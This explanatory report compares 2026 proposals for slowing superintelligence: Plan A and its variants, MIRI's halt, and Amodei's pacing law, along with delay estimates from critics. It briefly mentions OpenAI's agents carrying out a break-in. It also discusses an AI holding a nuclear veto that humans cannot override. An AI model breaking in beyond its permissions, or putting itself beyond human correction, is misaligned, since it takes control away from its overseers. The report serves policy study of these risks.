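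Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published an interview in which Kokotajlo discussed Plan A's chances. The authors think there is a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like the plan will happen, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world follows the plan and avoids total catastrophe. Kokotajlo supports the plan because the alternatives look worse.

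Critics disagree about what Plan A should slow down. In an online discussion, one reader complained that limits on data centres would achieve little if researchers discovered a method that needed much less computing power. The reader wanted legal penalties for sharing such discoveries, whereas Plan A requires companies to publish their research. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan already includes significant efforts to slow progress in methods, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, either could use it secretly.

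MIRI is closer to the critic, since its summary suggests restricting the publication of methods that would make superintelligence much cheaper to build. So even a measure that looks useful in many futures, such as keeping research secret, can be harmful under a particular plan. Secrecy makes it harder for terrorists and small companies to catch up, but it also makes it easier for a company to hide the values it has built into its AI.

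The AI Futures Project also describes a longer delay, Plan S, which aims to hold off superintelligence for more than 25 years. One of the authors conceded that it might be better than Plan A. Another proposal, Plan A*, would restrict the supply of chips but let methods improve. Its supporter thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years. It would also leave less computing power for a sudden race if the agreement failed.

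A reader of the announcement objected that the scenario does not consider the US government taking over AI companies, which might happen if voters and politicians came to see them as too powerful. This is a strong objection because a takeover could turn Plan A into something like MIRI's US National Project. Plan A spreads power by letting other companies and countries catch up, and a president who controlled the leading companies might refuse to allow that.

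The plan would also put society under great strain. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and everyone else depends on a "citizen's dividend" funded by AI. RAND's players struggled to find adequate tools for far smaller disruptions. The dividend could prevent poverty, but Kokotajlo expects political factions to be "totally destroyed and rebuilt". Nobody knows whether public order would survive that.

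The ending carries its own risk, because people give up an important part of their influence if AI systems hold a veto over nuclear weapons and no human can override it. Alexander answers that a trustworthy AI would use the veto only against disasters such as a coup or an unprovoked attack. But if the AI weren't trustworthy, people could no longer correct the mistake. Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers can't make AI trustworthy.

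### The 2026 proposals for pacing AI

Employees and executives of AI companies made more modest proposals in the same year. In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Like MIRI's off switch, these tools would create an option for later. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

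In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and that the break-in by OpenAI's agents could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian countries.

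Two months later, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, to accept outside testing and to let the evaluators in. The government could block dangerous models. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait voluntarily.

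In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these waits would gain. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume companies apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
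|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer almost too inadequate for words. He assumes six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited for permission to use the new one.

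Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, even the 90-day wait would provide less than half a year of extra time. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, and the other rules might add more delay, but the initial wait looks too short for its stated purpose.

The larger disagreement is about China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate something like Plan A or Plan S. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

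In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests that a single company could pause first. It would stop research on making AI more capable, move its staff to safety work and products, and resume the research if nobody else paused. This answers the objection that a lone pause would permanently hand the lead to less careful rivals. The company would still have to decide how long to wait and what counts as others pausing, and its investors might press for a quick decision.

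Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race. The November proposals partly meet this objection by relying on law and outside testing. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly supports both positions but considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate.

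The proposals differ most in how long they would delay superintelligence and in what they require of China.

| | MIRI's halt | Plan A | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | Stop dangerous AI development | Raise a joint limit slowly, then pause at the level of top experts | Wait before using a new model to build better ones |
| Likely delay | Possibly decades | About ten years, or longer if safety remains unsolved | Months, by Lifland's estimates |
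| Role of China | Must join for a lasting halt | Joint founder of the agreement | Coordination where possible, while keeping limits on chip exports |
| Main weakness | Little political support | Depends on unusually wise leaders | May buy too little time |

Some measures would help under every theory of victory, so planners can support them without first deciding which theory is right. Lifland supports Amodei's risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and MIRI wants governments to be able to see what AI developers are doing. Devices that verify how a data centre is using its chips would make both MIRI's halt and Plan A easier to enforce, and any agreement from Amodei's talks with China could rely on them too. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

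Kokotajlo now also thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This brings at least the start of Plan A closer to Amodei's proposals. Congress has done little so far. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and want to pass a bill, but that the White House may resist.

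According to Astral Codex Ten, the verification technology would take one or two years to prepare. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. A project that began in January 2027 might therefore finish only just in time.
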